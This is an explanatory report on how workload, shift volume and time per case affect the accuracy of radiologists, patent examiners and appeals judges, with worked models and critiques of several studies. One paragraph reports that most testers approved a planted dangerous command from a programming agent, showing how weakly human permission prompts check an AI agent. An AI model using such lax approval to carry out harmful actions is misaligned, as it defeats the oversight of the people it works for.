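# Workload, time pressure and the accuracy of professional reviewers

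## What workload means and how a worse decision is measured

Many professions consist largely of judging cases one after another. Radiologists read scans to decide which patients need further tests, benefits judges decide which claimants qualify, and patent examiners and parole boards grant or refuse applications. Managers must decide how many cases to give each reviewer, and the usual assumption is that past some point more work means worse decisions. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption since the 1940s. Their results conflict, partly because "workload" and "accuracy" mean different things in different studies.

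A manager might ask how many more mistakes a reviewer will make if their queue doubles. Something fairly close to this happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the American tribunal that hears appeals from veterans whose benefit claims have failed. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, a rise of 62%, and reported an accuracy rate of 94% for the second year. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives these figures and rejects the 94%. The figures don't show how workload affected mistakes, because the extra decisions could have come from more judges, longer days or less time for each file, and an "accurate" decision could be a correct one or merely one in which a colleague found no glaring fault.

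### Five quantities that share a name

Studies of workload measure at least five things:

- Time per case: how long a reviewer has, or is allowed, for one decision.
- Shift volume: the number of cases a reviewer decides in one working shift.
- Time on task: how long, or over how many cases, a reviewer has worked without a break.
- Hours worked: the length of the shift, and whether it falls by day or at night.
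- Yearly volume: the number of cases a reviewer decides in a year.

When the queue doubles, a reviewer can halve the time spent on each case, keep the same pace and work twice as long, skip breaks, or leave half the cases for the next day. The size of the queue alone therefore does not determine the time per case, the hours worked or the breaks taken.

A hypothetical benefits reviewer moves from eight-hour days to twelve-hour days. On the old schedule she works five days a week, decides 60 cases a day at eight minutes each, and takes one break, halfway through the day. On the new schedule she works three days a week, decides 72 cases a day at ten minutes each, and takes a break every two hours. She now decides a fifth more cases per day, and her working day is half as long again and ends late in the evening. But she has a quarter more time for each case, her longest run without a break has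 fallen from four hours to two, and over a year of 44 working weeks she decides 9,504 cases instead of 13,200. Whether her workload has gone up depends on which measure is used, so anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the measure.

Real shifts mix these quantities in the same way. The junior emergency radiologists in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* produced about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and their night reports needed correction no more often than their day reports. Night work may do little harm, or the slower pace could have offset the harm, as could the 24 hours of rest the hospital required before a night shift. Hours worked can also combine the effects of shift length and time of day. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* gathers evidence from several industries that accident risk rises with the length of a shift and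 also rises at night.

Yearly volume differs from the other measures of workload because more of it also means more practice. England's breast screening programme requires its readers to examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), but this minimum was not meant as a burden.

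Some definitions also include the difficulty of the cases. *Radiologist burnout* defines a radiologist's workload as the product of the number, size and complexity of examinations per unit of time. This seems right as a description of a hard day, but it is awkward as a research variable. A rise in the product could come from any of its parts, and complex cases produce more errors even when the reviewer has unlimited time.

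### Misses, false alarms and the decision threshold

Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A miss is a case with a real problem that the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound case that the reviewer stops or sends for further checks. Workload can increase one kind while reducing the other, so a single count of errors may hide both changes.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions on uncertain evidence, separates two reasons why the counts might change. Each case gives the reviewer some strength of evidence that something is wrong. Problem cases give stronger evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, and some sound cases look worse than some bad ones. The reviewer stops every case whose evidence exceeds a certain level. That level is the decision threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie in the reviewer's eyes, and so how well the reviewer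 tells problem cases from sound ones, however strict or lenient the threshold. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the plain share of problem cases caught, which depends on both.)

If H is the share of problem cases the reviewer stops and F the share of sound cases the reviewer stops, the usual formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity, c measures the threshold, and z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve.

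The table below shows a hypothetical reviewer who faces 1,000 cases, 20 of which have a real problem. In the middle column, she demands more evidence before she stops a case, but her ability is unchanged. In the last column, her ability has dropped.

| | At the start | More lenient, equally able | Less able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem cases stopped (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Misses | 4 | 8 | 10 |
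| False alarms (of 980 sound cases) | 98 | 30 | 104 |
| Sound cases passed | 882 | 950 | 876 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 89.8% | 96.2% | 88.6% |
| Approval rate | 88.6% | 95.8% | 88.6% |

Leniency doubles her misses from 4 to 8, but it also raises the share of her decisions that are right, because she now stops 30 sound cases instead of 98. (A reviewer who passed all 1,000 cases unread would be right 98% of the time.) Her threshold c has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, and her d′ has not changed. Whether she has become a worse reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. She now makes 4 more misses and 68 fewer false alarms, which is an improvement only if one miss does less harm than 17 false alarms.

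The two explanations differ in how false alarms change. A higher threshold lowers both hits and false alarms, as *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains for family doctors deciding which patients to refer for suspected cancer. A loss of sensitivity lowers hits but raises false alarms. A study that reports only the detection rate therefore cannot distinguish the two, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that much of the research on long monitoring tasks has this defect. They add that counting false alarms does not always solve the problem. If people raise almost none to begin with, the number can hardly fall, so a higher threshold looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

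The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among problem cases as among sound ones. If it doesn't, d′ can change when only the reviewer's threshold has changed. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, researchers told airport screeners to stop bags on weaker evidence than usual. This lowered d′ but did not significantly change a measure that allows for unequal variation. Conversely, a hurried screener who lets more bags through could have a higher d′ without having become better at telling problem bags from sound ones.

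### What the outcome measures are worth

All of this assumes that someone knows which 20 cases had the problem. Usually nobody does, so researchers use substitutes that vary widely in quality.

The best way to measure accuracy is to compare a reviewer's decision with what an independent source later shows to be true. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy proved it after screening or if a cancer came to light within the next three years. Among 1,069,566 women, screening found 8,761 cancers and 2,046 more appeared afterwards. They still had to assume that a woman with no later record was healthy, which will be wrong for some who moved abroad. Seeded test cases, which have known right answers and are placed in the reviewer's queue, give the same certainty without the wait. But people who know they are in a study may not behave as they do at work, and there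 is evidence of this in medical imaging.

Decisions can also be checked by blind second review, in which another reviewer judges the case without knowing the first decision or what happened afterwards. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, cites a study that shows how much the blinding matters. Radiologists reread earlier mammograms from women whose breast cancer came to light later. They identified signs of cancer in 41% of the images when blind to the later finding and in 75% when they knew of it. Published error rates in radiology range from about 4% to about 30%, partly for reasons like this. But the second reviewer's decision is also a matter of judgement. When three experienced radiologists blindly reread 60 abdominal scans, they had major disagreements with other people's earlier reports 26% of the time and with their own 32% of the time.

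Most routine second reviews are not blind. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scheme for rereading a sample of examinations, the second doctor can see the first report. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* notes that this is a problem when the second doctor is subordinate to the first. Reviewers' scoring habits also add noise. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* found discrepancies in 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 4.4% in other studies using RADPEER, and lists individual scoring tendencies among the possible reasons.

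Reversal on appeal has the advantage that an outside body does the judging, but it counts only cases that somebody chose to appeal, and a claimant who wins by mistake has no reason to do so. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, this measure gave a very different result from internal review. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the audit office of the US Congress, reports that staff attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled draft decisions in one category of appeal, which gave the Board an accuracy rate of 91.9% for fiscal year 2022. Over roughly the same period, the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that reached it. The attorneys looked only for mistakes that the Board calls "undebatable", while the court saw only contested cases. About three quarters of the recorded reasons for sending decisions back concerned inadequate explanation, which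 need not mean that the result was wrong. The true error rate is therefore neither 8% nor 80%, and it may not lie between them.

The number of errors that someone happened to notice and correct is an even weaker measure, because it depends on how carefully people were checking. In a busy department, the colleagues who might catch a mistake are busy too, so the number of recorded errors can fall even when reviewers are making more mistakes.

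The remaining measure is the bare approval rate, the share of cases a reviewer passes. It is the easiest figure to collect and the least informative about accuracy. In the table, it rises by seven points when the reviewer becomes lenient but stays the same when she loses much of her ability and her misses go from 4 to 10. It also changes with the mix of cases, even when the reviewer does not. The famous finding that parole judges refuse more often as a session wears on is based on an approval rate.

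Reviewers who let most cases through may be judging well or missing problems, and their accuracy has to be checked to find out which. In the English screening data, the share of cancers that experts detected did not measurably change over a run of cases, even though their recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case, as it might if they were tired and less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests from Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Careful users might well approve that many, since most requests are harmless. But when the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 143 of them refused it.

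### What each kind of study can establish

A good outcome measure shows that decisions got worse. To show that workload made them worse, a study also needs a fair comparison.

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who works under which conditions, so that the groups differ only by luck in everything else. If the results differ by more than luck would produce, the difference is an effect of the conditions. The conclusion covers only what the researchers varied. In one English trial with more than a million women, the second of two experts read each batch of mammograms in the opposite order from the first, in case both were tiring over the same patients. The change made no difference to cancer detection. This is strong evidence about reversing the order, but the trial didn't test the effect of doubling the batch. The trial had to be large because, when problems are rare, it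 is hard to tell a real effect from chance in a small study. For example, the four extra misses in the table, out of 20 problem cases, could easily be chance.

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure. The strength of the evidence depends on how that division came about. The main danger is what *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017) calls selective exposure. If an agency raises its quotas first in the offices with the worst backlogs, for example, those offices were already different from the others. At its best, a natural experiment is nearly as good as a trial. For almost 15 years the Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10%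 of draft decisions for review by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge about any legal error before the decision was issued. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared outcomes across nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Reversal is a poor measure of the Board's accuracy, but it is adequate for this comparison because random selection made the reviewed and unreviewed drafts alike.

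An observational comparison looks at differences that arise in normal work, such as those between busy and quiet days. By itself, it shows only that two things go together. For example, slower decisions may contain more mistakes because hard cases both take longer and go wrong more often, not because the extra time does harm. Researchers can rule out such rival explanations one at a time, as Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did in their analysis of time on task. The analysis uses data from the English trial but is observational, because the experts chose when to take breaks. Recalls fell whether an expert read a batch forwards or backwards, and in sessions of every length, so the fall did not come from easier cases at the end or from quick readers choosing long sessions. These checks cannot fully exclude the possibility that experts stopped when they felt tired, in which case the 200th mammogram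 of a run was mostly read by someone who still felt fresh.

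## Less time for each case

Of the five measures of workload, time per case has the most direct link to accuracy, because a reviewer with less time sees less of the evidence. At some point this must lead to more mistakes, but it is harder to say how many more, and whether professionals working at their normal pace have already reached that point.

### How evidence builds up

Psychologists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two answers keeps a running total of the evidence as it comes in, starting at zero. On average the total moves towards the right answer at a rate v, called the drift, while random noise of strength s pushes it up and down. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches +a first, and the wrong one if it reaches −a first.

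The boundary a is the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before deciding. A wider boundary makes the reviewer slower and more accurate on both problem cases and sound ones, so it is different from the decision threshold.

The model gives exact formulas for the share of wrong answers and for the average time taken:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The total moves v per unit of time on average, so its average finishing point is v times the mean decision time. It finishes at +a after a right answer and at −a after a wrong one, so its average finishing point is also a(1 − 2P(error)). Setting these two expressions equal and substituting the first formula for P(error) gives the second formula, the mean time.

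The table below shows the results for three boundaries, with v and s both set to 1. The last column shows what happens if every case gets exactly the average time and the reviewer must then pick whichever answer is ahead.

| Boundary a | Mean time | Errors when the reviewer chooses when to stop | Errors when every case gets exactly that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% | 19% |
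| 2 | 1.93 | 2% | 8% |

Each further increase in time per case prevents fewer errors. Widening the boundary from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.5 units of time per case and prevents 15 errors in every 100 cases. Widening it from 1 to 2 adds more than twice as much time and prevents only 10 more. Widening it from 2 to 3 would add about one more unit and prevent fewer than 2.

For the same reason, the effect of halving the time per case depends on the reviewer's starting boundary. A reviewer who starts with a boundary of 2 has to lower it to about 1.2, and her error rate rises from 2% to 9%. For a reviewer who starts with a boundary of 1, it rises from 12% to 21%. The careful reviewer's error rate increases more in proportion, nearly fivefold compared with less than double, but the hasty reviewer adds more errors per 100 cases.

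The last column matters for anyone who sets time limits. A reviewer who sets her own pace decides quickly when the evidence happens to accumulate fast, and uses the time she saves on cases where it stays near zero. A fixed limit on each case prevents this and, at an average of 1.93 units, raises her error rate from 2% to 8%.

Psychologists developed the model for choices that take a second or so, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Examining a patent application takes many hours, and the evidence arrives unevenly. An examiner may search all day without result and then find the one document that settles the case. In the model, errors also fall to zero given enough time, whereas real errors level off because the file may not contain the answer or experts disagree about what it means. The formulas therefore cannot predict a radiologist's or an examiner's error rate. The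 general shape probably still applies, since reviewers who look at the most informative material first will learn less from each further hour.

### Why observed reading times mislead

When studies record how long each decision took, the slow decisions are often less accurate than the quick ones. This reveals little about the value of time, because in the model harder cases both take longer and produce more errors. Suppose the drift is 0.5 on hard cases instead of 1, and the reviewer keeps her boundary at 1. She takes longer on the hard cases (0.92 units instead of 0.76) and makes more errors (27% instead of 12%). If she widens her boundary to 1.5 for them, she takes 1.9 units and still gets 18% wrong. To bring the hard cases down to 12%, she would need about 3 units, four times what she spends on an easy case.

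In her records, longer decisions are more often wrong, even though every extra minute made her more accurate. This may also explain why a case-control study in neuroradiology found longer reading times for cases with errors. Comparing colleagues has the opposite problem. A more able reviewer, with a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1, decides in 0.48 units of time and makes only 2% errors, so speed would look harmless or even beneficial.

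To get round both problems, researchers can tell people to hurry, or they can find an employer that changes how much time it allows.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde, Ruchman and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal CT scans, from a set of 53, at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The share of reports with a major miss rose from 10% (6 of 60) at normal speed to 26.6% (16 of 60) at double speed.

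A gap this large would be unusual by chance (p = 0.032), and four of the five radiologists did worse when they hurried. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. If all 120 reports were independent, the true rise could plausibly be from about 3 to 30 percentage points, but they are not fully independent because the same five people wrote them.

The instruction was also artificial, because these radiologists had to speed up on every case, whereas a radiologist with a long list can hurry through routine follow-ups and keep time for complicated patients. They may also have had little practice at that pace. But they may have concentrated harder than they do at work, which would make the experiment understate the harm. A count of misses doesn't show whether the radiologists became less able to detect abnormalities or more reluctant to report them. The study is good evidence that halving a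 radiologist's time can do serious harm, but the 26.6% figure isn't reliable enough for planning.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

The largest body of evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives each examiner a set number of hours per application and reduces those hours when it promotes them. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses these reductions to study how having less time affects examiners' decisions.

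A patent examiner spends about 19 hours on an average application. This covers reading it, searching for earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writing any rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. The time allotted depends only on the technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). Each promotion cuts it by roughly 10 to 15%, so an examiner at GS-14 has about half as much time for the same application as one at GS-7. Examiners can spend more time on some applications than on others, but the patent office strongly encourages them to meet their quota every two weeks.

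The law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who wants to refuse one must find a reason and write it down, and an examiner who cannot find a reason in the time available must grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected examiners who were short of time to grant invalid patents rather than err in both directions.

The study covers 1.4 million patent applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, matched to staff lists showing the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small groups of examiners in the same field, so senior examiners don't simply get better inventions. The statistical model gives every examiner a separate baseline, so it compares each one with themselves before and after promotion. It also adjusts for changes over the years that affected everyone.

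The table shows the hours allotted in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the grant rate across all fields.

| Grade | Hours per application | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) | The same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
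| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, signs some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14, signs all decisions alone | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. The grant rate rose with promotion in each of the 37 technical fields that Frakes and Wasserman examined separately, although in a few it dipped after the first promotion.

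Examiners also seem to have searched less. They found 55% of the prior art cited in the patents they issued, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by 5 points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 2 points after allowing for experience. The share of rejections made for obviousness, which averaged 45%, also fell by about 5 points. These rejections take longer than others because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Both measures are crude, because the citation figure covers only successful applications and the rejection figure doesn't record how strong an objection was.

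### Whether the extra patents were weaker

Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the grant rate rises only because junior examiners refuse too much and senior ones get it right. They looked at about 172,000 American patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. If promotion only corrected excessive strictness, the additional patents should have been granted abroad as often as the rest.

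Both foreign offices accepted 44% of these inventions overall, but the rate was 7 points lower for patents issued at GS-14 than for those issued at GS-7. If examiners grant more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents must be worse than the average, even though nobody can identify the individual patents that an examiner would have refused with more time.

Foreign patent offices also make mistakes, so a refusal in Europe or Japan doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. The study claims only that the extra patents were more doubtful than usual. An earlier version of the study, from 2014, looked at renewals instead and found that owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew GS-14 patents after four years. This is weaker evidence of invalidity, because owners renew patents that make money, and a valid patent may make none.

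### Experience and authority

Promotion changes more than the time an examiner has for each case. A promoted examiner is also more experienced, earns more and, near the top of the scale, no longer needs a colleague's signature. Any of these could make an examiner more lenient.

Experience is the easier explanation to test, because examiners reach the same grade at different speeds. Once examiners have a few years' experience, their grant rates tend to fall the longer they stay at a grade, then jump at the next promotion. After nine years or more at GS-14, examiners' grant rates are over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If experience made examiners more lenient, the rates should have kept rising. The same pattern counts against pay as the cause, since examiners keep getting raises within a grade.

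Signing authority is harder to rule out as an explanation. An examiner gains the right to sign some decisions alone in the middle of GS-13, and all of them at GS-14. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates rise at the earlier promotions too, and their figures support this. Of the 18.6-point rise, 14.8 points come before the examiner can sign anything alone. After allowing for experience, the rise is 10.3 points, of which 6.6 come before that stage.

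However, supervisors may informally relax their checks as an examiner is promoted. The authors concede that this would change the meaning of their results, but they give two reasons to doubt it. First, obviousness rejections fall the most, as expected if time is short, whereas an examiner who was slacking would have no special reason to drop those. Second, supervisors could produce the pattern within each grade only by loosening their checks at every promotion and then slowly tightening them again.

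These replies are persuasive but not conclusive. Most examiners leave the lowest grades within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience, and the highest promotions bring new authority. The promotion from GS-12 to GS-13 offers the cleanest comparison, because examiners often stay at this level for years and gain no signing rights. The 13% cut in hours at that step comes with a rise in the grant rate of 1.7 to 3.3 points, depending on how the model treats experience. Both the cut and the rise are modest, and this is probably the study's best estimate of the effect of time alone.

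### Drug patents and two extra hours

The later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), uses the exact date of each promotion, which makes it possible to track decisions quarter by quarter. It covers patents on approved drugs. The two main kinds are patents on the active ingredient and "secondary" patents on other features, such as a slow-release version or a new way to take the drug.

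Examiners with good tools for searching chemical structures can check a new molecule fairly quickly. Judging whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgement. If time affects accuracy, cutting it should harm decisions on secondary patents, such as those for slow-release versions, more than decisions on new molecules.

In the year after a promotion, the share of secondary patents that the European office also accepted was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before, against an average of 86%. For active-ingredient patents the drop was 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 162. The difference between the two drops was larger than chance would readily explain. The drop was also smaller where American examiners may have been able to use a European search report, which would have saved them some work.

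European acceptance was steady before the promotion, fell when it happened, stayed low for several quarters and then gradually returned to its old level, so examiners seem to adapt. The gap between GS-11 and GS-14 is about 10 points. Three promotions separate those grades, so the gap would be close to 30 points if each drop of nearly 10 points had lasted. A study covering only the months after a cut in time will therefore overstate the permanent damage.

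The recovery may also occur because examiners take special care while they hope for promotion and relax for a while once they have it. But in February 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whether promoted or not. European acceptance of secondary patents rose afterwards, while acceptance of active-ingredient patents did not. This supports the time-pressure explanation, but not decisively, because the Office also revised how examiners earn credit for their work and how it appraises them that year.

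### What doubling the time would buy

The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that it would be wasteful for the Patent Office to give examiners more time to prevent bad patents. He reasoned that hardly any patents matter commercially, so it is cheaper to let the courts examine the few that do. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced his guesses with estimates based on the promotion data.

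They calculated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year in staff and lead the Patent Office to grant 27% fewer patents. Fewer lawsuits would save $491 million, and fewer challenges before the Office's tribunal would save $112 million. Applicants would also save $301 million in legal fees, because examiners with more time would need fewer rounds of correspondence. The total savings would be $904 million, well above the cost.

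The savings exceed the cost only if legal fees are included. Without the fees, the savings come to $603 million. Frakes and Wasserman are cautious about the fees and count them as zero when they compare their figures with Lemley's. The lawsuit savings are also uncertain. They come to $572 million a year before discounting for delay, but range from $432 million to $2.3 billion under other assumptions about how much money is at stake in a typical case. On cautious assumptions, doubling therefore roughly breaks even. The calculation leaves out the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices and blocking competitors, and including it would strengthen the case for doubling.

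A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, welcomes the article's estimates but asks whether the Office could hire enough examiners of the same quality, and whether results from promotions apply to a general increase in time. The second question matters less for GS-14 examiners, who decide 59% of applications. Doubling their time per application would give them about what a GS-7 examiner has now, which is within the range of the data. Most other examiners would get more time than anyone in the data has had. If returns diminish as they do in the drift-diffusion model, the gain for those examiners would be smaller than a straight-line extrapolation suggests.

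Patent lawyers have been more hostile. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) objects that courts and tribunals have applied shifting standards of validity, so there is no fixed set of bad patents to remove. It also notes that the professors only "hope" the patents lost would be invalid. Gene Quinn, the site's founder, adds that an examiner with twice the time may still miss the best prior art, which an opponent with a million-dollar litigation budget will find later. Quinn is right that examination cannot be made perfect at any affordable price, but this does not answer the finding that examiners with more time issue fewer doubtful patents.

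For drugs, Frakes and Wasserman considered a smaller change, 50% more time for secondary applications. It would cost about $20 million a year and save $32 million in litigation, though the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from $4 million to $47 million, so the saving could be less than the cost. The larger effect would be on drug prices. They estimate that consumers would gain $3.9 billion because some cheap generic versions would arrive earlier. However, drug companies that expect less profit may develop fewer new drugs, and estimates of that loss vary widely.

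In a short summary of their work, Frakes and Wasserman accept that promoted examiners can work faster, but argue that their time per case is cut by more than their extra skill justifies. They suggest making each cut smaller, or phasing it in over a year instead of imposing it from the next two-week period. Either change would be cheaper than giving every examiner more time. The drug-patent results give some reason to try the phase-in, since examiners there needed most of a year to adjust.

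## Cases per shift: the evidence from radiology

Much of the research on workload in radiology measures the number of scans a radiologist reads per shift, because hospitals record this number but seldom set how long a radiologist may spend on each scan. Researchers usually compare shifts on which a radiologist made an error with ordinary shifts. The shifts with errors tend to be busier, but this would be true even if a heavy workload did not affect accuracy, because reading more scans gives a radiologist more chances to make an error.

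### A study of 2.9 million examinations

Tarek Hanna, Christine Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) did the largest study of this kind, using the 2015 records of a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Second readers and the practice's own quality checks found major discrepancies in 4,294 of 2,922,377 examinations, or about one in 680, and a committee confirmed each one.

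The average shift contained 67.60 examinations, but shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 118.96, or 76% more. The researchers concluded that longer shifts and higher volumes are associated with more errors. radRounds' *Radiologists Make More Mistakes When Working Longer Hours*, a summary on a professional network for radiologists, advises managers to consider the findings when scheduling shifts.

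### Why shifts with errors are busier anyway

A radiologist who reads 120 scans in a shift has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one who reads 60. Shifts that contain a mistake will therefore be busier than average even if every scan carries the same risk. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Similarly, if a university asks its students how large their classes are, the average answer will exceed the true average class size, because larger classes contribute more answers.

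Suppose a department's radiologists get one examination in 1,000 wrong, whether a shift has 20 examinations or 80. Over 1,000 shifts of each kind, they make 20 errors on the light shifts and 80 on the heavy ones. If we ignore the few shifts with more than one error, the shifts with an error average (20 × 20 + 80 × 80) / 100 = 68 examinations, while all shifts average 50. Anyone who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that heavy shifts make the radiologists less accurate.

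The general formula needs only the mean number of examinations per shift, μ, and its standard deviation, σ. If every examination carries the same small risk p, a shift of n examinations contains an error with a probability of about np. Shifts therefore enter the error group in proportion to n, and their average volume is

mean of n² / mean of n = (μ² + σ²) / μ = μ + σ²/μ

The risk p cancels, so the gap depends only on how much shifts vary in size. In the hypothetical department σ is 30, so the formula gives 50 + 900/50 = 68.

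For the teleradiology shifts, Hanna and colleagues give a standard deviation of 60.24. A constant error rate would then produce an average of

67.60 + 60.24² / 67.60 ≈ 121

examinations on shifts with an error. The actual average was 118.96, so the gap is no larger than a constant error rate would produce.

This calculation uses published averages rather than the records themselves, and it is approximate for two reasons. First, the formula counts a shift with two errors twice. Correcting for that lowers the prediction to between 117 and 119, depending on how the volumes are distributed. Second, it is unclear which shifts the 67.60 covers, because Hanna and colleagues label it as the average for all shifts but also say they compared shifts with and without discrepancies. If it covers only shifts without discrepancies, the prediction rises to about 127, which is more than the actual figure.

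The match counts against a steep rise in the risk of error per examination as volume increases. If that risk had doubled whenever the volume quadrupled, shifts with an error would have averaged roughly 140 examinations, assuming a typical skewed distribution of volumes and a similar mix of cases across shifts. The match doesn't prove that the risk was constant, because heavy shifts may have contained easier examinations, which would hide a real effect.

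Two further findings are also what we would expect if every examination carried the same independent risk of error. Shifts with several discrepancies were busier than shifts with one, and radiologists worked faster on shifts with a discrepancy, at about 13 examinations an hour compared with 11 on other shifts. The pace on those other shifts had a standard deviation of 6.8, so if pace is unrelated to the length of the shift, a constant risk would produce a gap of about four examinations an hour, twice the one observed. The difference in pace therefore does not show that reading 16% more slowly would prevent errors.

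### The peak after ten hours

Hanna and colleagues also report that errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* repeats these figures as evidence that errors are more common late in a shift. But the peak is a count of errors, and calculating the risk would require dividing the count for each hour by the number of examinations radiologists read in that hour.

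The errors were also surprisingly concentrated late in the shift, with half occurring at or after the median of 10 hours. In a 12-hour shift at a steady pace, the last two hours contain a sixth of the examinations. To account for half the errors, each of those examinations would have to be five times as likely to produce an error as an earlier one, and the ratio would be higher still if many shifts ended before 12 hours. By comparison, residents in another study made major errors about twice as often in the last two hours of 12-hour night shifts.

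Work may have piled up towards the end of the teleradiology shifts, or the figures may partly reflect how long the shifts were. The median was 10 hours and the middle half of the values spanned only two hours, which looks more like a set of shift lengths than of times within shifts. If so, size-biased sampling applies again, because longer shifts contain more examinations. The peak is therefore weak evidence for a ten-hour limit.

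### Two smaller studies with the same flaw

Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, made a similar comparison at an American academic hospital. They found errors in 654 reports by the hospital's neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain, spine, head and neck. Shifts with an error averaged 46.58 examinations, compared with 34.09 for shifts with no documented error.

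The standard deviation for the shifts without an error was 18.60, so a constant risk per examination predicts an average of 34.09 + 18.60²/34.09 ≈ 44 examinations for the shifts with errors. Strictly, the formula requires a baseline that includes the shifts with errors, which brings the prediction nearer to 45. A standard deviation of about 21 would explain the whole gap. Size-biased sampling therefore accounts for most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. It leaves one or two examinations per shift unexplained, and the average for the shifts with errors could easily be off by one through chance.

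Size-biased sampling does not affect another comparison in the same study, because it is between two kinds of error. Shifts averaged 49.50 examinations when a radiologist overlooked an abnormality and 43.26 when a radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Busy shifts may therefore lead radiologists to overlook more, perhaps because they search each image less thoroughly. However, the figures are inconsistent, since the two averages combine into 46.58 only if just over half the errors were oversights, and the reported share is 84%.

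In the Netherlands, Ömer Kasalak and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' workloads on days when they made errors with their usual workloads. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (2023), they searched three years of CT reports issued during office hours for later corrections of overlooked abnormalities. For each of the 49 errors they found, they calculated the radiologist's workload that day as a percentage of that radiologist's daily average.

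In a study that Allegretto describes in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?*, radiologists' workload on days when they made an error was 121% of their daily average. According to Allegretto, the researchers concluded that radiologists had generally worked 21% harder on those days, and they advised caution whenever the caseload exceeds the usual level. They tested the 121% against a benchmark of 100%, the average for a working day. But even if the risk per unit of work is constant, errors fall more often on days with more work. The right benchmark is then 100% plus the square of the day-to-day variation, measured as the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily output divided by its average. If that variation is 46%, the benchmark is 100% + 21% = 121%, the same as the study's result.

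Variation of 46% is plausible for doctors who read all day on some days and spend part of other days in meetings or teaching. The figure in the American neuroradiology data is 55%, although that includes differences between types of shift. If the Dutch figure was only 25%, a constant risk would predict 106%, and most of the excess would remain unexplained.

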